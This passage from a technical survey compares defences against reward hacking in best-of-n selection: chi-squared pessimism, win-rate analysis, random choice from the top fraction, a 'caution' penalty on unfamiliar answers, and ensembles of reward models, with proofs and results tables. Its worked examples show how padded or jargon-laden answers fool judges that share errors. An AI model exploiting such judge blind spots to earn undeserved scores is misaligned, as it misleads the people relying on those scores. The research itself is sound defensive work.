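| MATH | Pessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
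| MATH | Best-of-8,192 | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

Pessimism clearly prevented a loss with OASST on GSM8K. It made no difference with the Llama judge, and many of the other gaps are within the margins of error (about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH). The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best γ for each case but fixes n at 8,192. Huang and colleagues point out that all three tasks have right or wrong answers, and that their theory predicts little advantage over a well-chosen n on such tasks. They did not test the cases where the method should help most, such as grading the quality of a proof.

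### The dispute over win rate

Adam Block, a co-author of that work, later argued that its case against best-of-n depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) replace expected true quality with the *win rate*. This is the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting as half. People who compare chatbots usually report which of two answers they prefer, so nobody observes a numerical true quality.

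They also measure the judge's error differently, using the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is the average disagreement between the judge and the truth about which of two ordinary answers is better. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the choice made by best-of-n. Either error can be small when the other is large. A judge that is off by 0.01 has a tiny squared error, but it may order half of all pairs wrongly if the answers are nearly equal in quality.

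Their measure of coverage is

$$\mathcal{E}_M(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x\max\bigl(0,\;Q(x)-M\,P(x)\bigr),$$

the share of the better policy's probability that is out of reach if selection may make no answer more than $M$ times likelier. For a policy that picks from the best 1% of answers, it is one half at $M=50$ and zero at $M=100$.

Sriraman and Block prove that every method has, in some case, a win-rate regret of at least the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M$ over all $M$, up to a constant. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. They also construct cases in which the regret of chi-squared pessimism, even with its best penalty, is arbitrarily many times larger than that of a simpler rule. One weakness under this measure is that its weights depend on the sizes of the scores. In the four-answer example, raising A's score from 8 to 10 leaves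 the ranking unchanged but raises A's share of the returned answers from 50% to 67%.

The two results are compatible, as the earlier judge with one blind spot shows. With that judge, best-of-50 has an average quality of 1.99 and a win rate of about 93%. If the flawed answers had a quality of −300 instead of −3, the average quality would fall to about −12.5, but the win rate would stay the same because a slightly dull answer and one that recommends a fatal dose each count as one lost comparison.

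Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare answers with a large effect on average quality, and Sriraman and Block explain that such answers hardly affect the win rate. Win rate is a reasonable measure for everyday chat, where a bad answer wastes a minute of the user's time. Expected quality is the better objective where a few outputs can do great damage, and the older criticism of best-of-n still applies there. Sriraman and Block report that in the earlier experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did at least as well as the more complicated method or needed fewer draws, which gives their position some practical support.

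### Choosing at random from the top

Best-of-n can still hack the judge under the win-rate measure if n is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simple.

1. Draw N answers and get their scores.
2. Keep the $N/M$ highest-scoring ones, rounding up.
3. Return one of these at random.

With $M=50$, this method is the same as best-of-n for up to 50 draws. With 1,000 draws, it picks at random from the top 20 answers. In a large pool, no answer becomes more than about 50 times more likely, so extra draws only locate the top 2% of the ranking more precisely. Up to a constant, regret is at most $\mathcal{E}_M+M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+1/N$. Unlike the bound for best-of-n, this bound never rises with $N$.

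For the judge with the blind spot, the average true quality works out as follows.

| Draws | Best-of-n | Random choice from the top fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.07 |
| 1,000 | −0.71 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | −3.00 | 2.17 |

The random choice returns a flawed answer about 5% of the time at every pool size. It does slightly better than even best-of-n's peak, which is 2.01 near 70 draws.

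Sriraman and Block say that the variant "provably eliminates" reward hacking, which is true for increases in N, but setting $M$ too high does the same damage as too many draws. With $M=1{,}000$, the top group of a large pool consists almost entirely of flawed answers. Finding a good $M$ requires labels of true quality, as finding a good n does with HedgeTune. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where nobody needs to vary the number of draws. Their paper is theoretical, so how well the rule works with real judges is an open question. The guarantee also weakens when the answers are compared with another model's, as in benchmarks that measure the win rate against GPT-4. The last term of the bound then becomes $\sqrt{M/N}$, and the other two grow with the mismatch between the two models.

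### Caution: lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Both of these methods use only scores, so they treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one is typical of the chatbot and the other is bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to tell them apart by reversing a technique from reinforcement learning. In that technique, an agent gets a bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, because bad predictions are a sign of novelty. The paper instead penalizes answers that such a network predicts badly.

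1. Collect the chatbot's ordinary answers to a set of training questions. No labels are necessary.
2. Run each answer through the judge and record the activations of one of its inner layers, $T(x)$.
3. Train a small network to produce a prediction $P_\theta(x)$ of these activations.
4. For each new answer, subtract the squared prediction error from the judge's score, and return the answer with the highest result.

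The adjusted score is

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x)=r(x)-\lambda\,\bigl\|P_\theta(x)-T(x)\bigr\|^2,$$

after rescaling both terms to the same spread. The selection step uses no gradients, but training the predictor does. The operator also needs the judge's inner activations, which rules out test programs and commercial graders that return only a verdict.

In one example, the answer the judge scored highest out of 1,000 for a laundry problem was long, did not follow the required format and gave 50 pounds instead of 100. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

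The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the chatbot and OASST as the judge. The predictor trained only on GSM8K questions. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard has reasoning tasks from other fields. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
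| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper reports a relative improvement of 15.5%, which compares caution's highest accuracy with the judge's accuracy at 512 draws. When both use 512 draws, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. The paper also describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with the number of draws, but in its table accuracy falls 1.5 points from the peak.

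The last row is the most surprising, because on two of the three tasks the best method ignored the judge's score and returned the most typical answer. The paper attributes this to the judge failing on harder questions. Formatting may also contribute. Many BigBench-Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, so 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve, and many of the selected answers may have failed because the checker couldn't read them. Preferring typical answers would help avoid unreadable ones without detecting any errors of reasoning.

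A further test on GSM8K supports using the judge's own activations as the target. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 draws was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. Another test kept the judge's activations as the target and varied only the predictor. A larger predictor reproduced the activations more accurately but selected worse answers, with 78.4–80.2% correct at 512 draws, compared with 81.3–82.2% for the small ones. The paper's explanation is that a very good predictor is also accurate on unfamiliar answers, so it no longer flags them.

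The paper proves that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. Each answer is a normally distributed list of numbers, and true quality is a weighted sum of them. The judge's weights are right for some directions in this space and wrong for the others, and the predictor detects answers that lie far out in the wrong directions. In the smallest such case, an answer has two independent standard normal features, $a$ and $b$. True quality is $a$, the judge's score is $a+b$, and the penalty is $b^2$.

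Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers then gives an average quality of 1.77, the same as with the earlier judge whose random errors varied as much as quality. The best possible average is 2.51. With the penalty, the irrelevant feature adds $b-b^2$ to the score, which is never more than 0.25, so an answer can hardly win because of it, and the average quality rises to about 2.3. In the paper's general version, selection with the penalty falls short of the best possible quality by a share that shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows, while the share for best-of-n stays the same.

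This result is less relevant to reward hacking than it appears. In the linear setting, the quality of the best-of-n winner keeps rising with n even without caution, only more slowly, so caution makes the search more efficient but has no decline to prevent. The theorem also assumes that the judge errs only in directions unfamiliar to the predictor. If a chatbot often pads its answers, padding becomes familiar, and caution would not remove the undeserved points that padding earns.

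### Averaging several judges

Disagreement between judges is another sign that a score is doubtful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises two 2023 papers on ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues found that combining the scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest one, can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when the training labels are noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. But even the members of the separately pretrained ensembles shared some errors, which optimisation still exploited.

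Afrin and Shihab explain this by splitting the judges' errors into a part the judges share and a part that differs between them. Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 5, and two judges score them as follows.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average score | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses confident jargon | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Long and padded | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

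Only one of the two judges overrates jargon, so averaging their scores halves that error. Both overrate padding, so averaging still selects the padded answer. Taking the lower score also selects it. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) increases its lead, because both judges give it the same score.

The general formulas show the same pattern. If each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ, then

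$$\text{variance of the average error}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J},\qquad\text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{(J-1)(1-\rho)}{J}.$$

A higher correlation between the judges' errors increases the error that a search can exploit and reduces the disagreement that might reveal it. The following results are for 100 draws and two judges, with normal distributions and errors that vary as much as true quality does.

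| Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Expected disagreement | True quality of the winner | Overestimation | Afrin and Shihab's limit on overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.90 | 1.42 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 2.96 |
| 1 (one judge used twice) | 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.03 |

The last column comes from their theorem on finite search. If the average error has variance $v$ and light tails, the winner of $K$ draws is overestimated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant error on the request. The winner's true quality falls below that of the best answer in the pool by at most twice that amount. The limit is loose in this example because an answer with a large error also needs good quality to win, but it correctly implies that less correlated errors make selection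 safer. The theorem also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still have light tails of the same size given the search history. A search that has found a blind spot would violate this condition.

No calculation on the judges' scores alone can measure the shared error. If two judges both score an answer 8, its quality may be 8 with no error or 5 with a shared error of 3. An operator therefore needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

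A single imperfect anchor makes judges seem to share errors, because its own mistakes appear in every judge's measured error. If two judges have independent errors of variance 1 and the anchor has an independent error of variance 0.5, the judges' errors seem to have a correlation of 0.33 instead of zero. Measuring the judges against two anchors with independent errors removes this distortion, but such anchors are hard to find. The two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended requests.

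Real judges shared much of their error. With 32 draws from the small chatbot SmolLM2, using a panel of four reward models instead of one reduced overestimation from 1.19 to 0.80, as measured by a separate reward model. The loss compared with the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.56 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.52. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

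Afrin and Shihab ran a stricter test on GSM8K, where the answer key supplied the true quality, comparing all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models. The full panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also tried five alternatives to the plain average, including taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting by error correlations, but none was reliably better. The plain average selected a correct answer for 10% of the test questions, while perfect selection from the same answers would have reached about 37%. Only 3% of the chatbot's answers were correct, so the size of these differences may not carry over to stronger models.

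Afrin and Shihab also offer a certificate that bounds overestimation on a task, using pairs of answers scored by the panel and two anchors. With the 80 pairs available, the bound was too loose to exclude anything. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

### What each method needs, and what defeats it

These methods have different requirements, but none needs the generator's probabilities, so all of them can work with a chatbot behind a commercial interface.

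| Method | Needs about the judge | Extra training | Labels of true quality | Errors that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared pessimism | Scores on a bounded scale | None | To choose γ | Overrated answers that are already common |
| Random choice from the top | A ranking | None | To choose M | Flawed answers that fill the top group |
| Caution | Scores and inner activations | A small predictor | To choose λ | Errors on familiar-looking answers |
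| Average of several judges | Comparable scores from each judge | None if suitable judges exist | To measure shared errors | Errors that the judges share |

Any of the four remedies can reduce the problem of a rare, strange answer that fools one judge. Limiting how much more likely an answer can become keeps the strange answer rare, cautious scoring gives it a lower score, and a second judge may not make the same mistake.

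All four remedies fail when the judges share an error that affects many answers. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's answers are padded and every available judge gives them the highest scores. Choosing at random from the top-scoring fiftieth then returns only padded answers. Chi-squared pessimism returns a padded answer at least a fifth of the time, and usually more often, because it gives those answers the largest weights. Caution treats padding as normal, and averaging the judges' scores still ranks padded answers highest. The operator would have to correct the judge. Even retraining it on reweighted examples, as Fannjiang and Listgarten do for molecules and materials, helps only if some labelled examples show that padded answers deserve lower scores than the judge gives them.
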